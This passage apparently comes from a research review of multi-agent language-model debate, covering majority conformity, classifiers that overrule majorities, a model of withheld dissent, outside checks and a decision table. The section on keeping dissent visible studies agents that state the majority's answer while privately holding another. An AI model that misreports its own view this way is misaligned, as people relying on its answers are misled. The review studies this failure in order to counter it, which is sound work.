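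The prompt worked much better when the team used the answer key to apply it only to agents that had started with the correct answer and kept that answer when reconsidering alone. Accuracy in the highest-risk group then rose by 14.6 points. Selecting these agents requires knowing who is right. Without the key, the team's classifier predicted adoption well (AUC 0.80) but was much worse at predicting harmful adoption (0.66).

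The system can also side with the minority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The final vote was split 2–1 on 686 of them, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about one in four. Siding with the minority in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but doing so on every split vote would have given the wrong answer on the other 511.

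One method trains a classifier on 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often the agents endorsed each other's reasoning. When the classifier overruled the majority, the minority was right 81.2% of the time, counting only cases in which one side was right. It therefore corrected roughly four errors for every one it introduced, and any ratio above one improves accuracy. A language model judging the same logs found more of the correct minorities, but overruled so many correct majorities that accuracy fell.

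He and colleagues attribute the method's success to avoiding a language model's judgement, but eight of the 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. Two others, the vote margin and the number of final answers, are the same for every 2–1 split, so they can't help distinguish one split from another. The team also chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the gain there. A threshold that never overrules anyone gives a gain of zero, so the best threshold can't produce a loss, and positive gains on all six datasets are less impressive than they sound. The method requires labelled debates from the same kind of task. It also requires at least one model to still disagree when the debate ends, so it could do nothing about the unanimous "pass" on `last_n`.

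### Keeping dissent visible

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, study how to preserve that minority. Their model separates an agent's private answer from its public one. When the two would conflict with the majority, the agent does one of two things:

- With probability $c$ it withholds its answer and states the majority's. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$.
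- Otherwise it states its own answer. Visible dissent leads agents to reconsider, which moves them towards the correct answer at a net rate $\gamma$.

Suppose only a few agents are right. Per round, their number shrinks at a rate of $ca$ through adoption and grows at a rate of $(1-c)\gamma$ through open dissent. The correct minority spreads if $(1-c)\gamma > ca$, which is the same as

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

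With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical rate $c^*$ is 0.55. A group that withholds dissent less often than this can recover from a wrong majority. If agents adopt what they state more readily, with $a = 0.9$, $c^*$ falls to 0.40. If reconsidering is as likely to lead to the wrong answer as to the right one, $\gamma$ is zero and open dissent doesn't help. Results may differ between studies of debate because some groups were above the critical rate and others were below it.

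In tests with nine models, the gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose relative to $c^*$. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Switching off a model's reasoning also increased the gain, because reasoning agents adopted the majority's answer more readily in private.

When Mansuri and colleagues made agents always withhold dissent, the gain nearly vanished. Making them always voice it helped only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal. The main task also gave each agent different private clues, which makes speaking up more valuable than it would be among copies of a model that have all read the same exam question.

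### Checking outside the debate, or refusing to answer

An outside check can provide information about which agent is right, which all these methods lack. Hao and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call for a verifier or another correctness signal. For `last_n`, one call with `n = 0` is enough to show which answer is correct. Shu's results suggest running such a check before the agents see one another's answers, when correcting a single vote can still change the outcome.

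If no check is available, the system can decline to answer. In RAudit, Chang and Geng propose "informed refusal" for debates in which the arguments score well but the agents still disagree. The system then reports the answers in dispute, the kind of evidence that is missing, and a question whose answer would settle the matter.

At Round 0 of the `last_n` debate, such a report could read: "The agents disagree on whether the function passes or fails. Nobody has run it with `n = 0`. What does `last_n([4, 7, 9], 0)` return?" A person could act on this immediately, but if they were given only the 3–2 vote, they would have to review the function from scratch.

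The proposal doesn't cover conformity, because refusal requires continued disagreement. In the `last_n` debate, refusal would no longer be possible once agents D and E changed their votes. A safer version would also refuse when a Round 0 split disappeared without any grounded update. Chang and Geng didn't test how often refusals were justified or whether the suggested questions helped.

### A decision table

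If several rows of this table apply, an outside check should take priority over anything based on votes. "Experiment" means that at least one study tested the action or a close equivalent, often on small or older models. "Judgement" means that the action follows from the arguments above but still needs to be tested.

| Observed state | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A test or calculation can check the answer | Run it before the exchange if possible, and let a decisive failure overrule the vote | Experiment: Shu, on code |
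| Different models agree in Round 0 | Return the answer without a debate | Experiment: *HCP-MAD* |
| Copies of one model agree in Round 0 | Return the answer if an error would be cheap; otherwise ask a different model | Judgement |
| Round 0 has a majority and some dissent | Let the agents reconsider alone, or run one or two exchanges | Experiment, with mixed results: Hao and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
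| Round 0 has no majority | Run one or two exchanges, then vote | Experiment, indirect: Li and colleagues, on ties |
| Two exchanges are over and the leading answer hasn't changed | Stop | Experiment: the 14-round comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues |
| The majority changed during the debate | Keep the final vote, unless labelled debates with the same models show more collapses than corrections | Experiment: Li and colleagues |
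| A minority remains, and several hundred labelled split votes are available | Train a classifier to decide when to overrule the majority | Experiment, one study: He and colleagues |
| Agents give different answers in private and in public | Tell them to state their disagreement | Experiment, on tasks with private clues: Mansuri and colleagues |
| A split became unanimous without a grounded update | Report the Round 0 vote with the answer, and look for an outside check | Judgement |
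| Confidence is below a calibrated threshold | Send the question to a person | Experiment: *From Debate to Decision* |
| The agents stay split and both sides argue well | Refuse, and state which evidence would settle the question | Judgement: proposed by Chang and Geng, untested |
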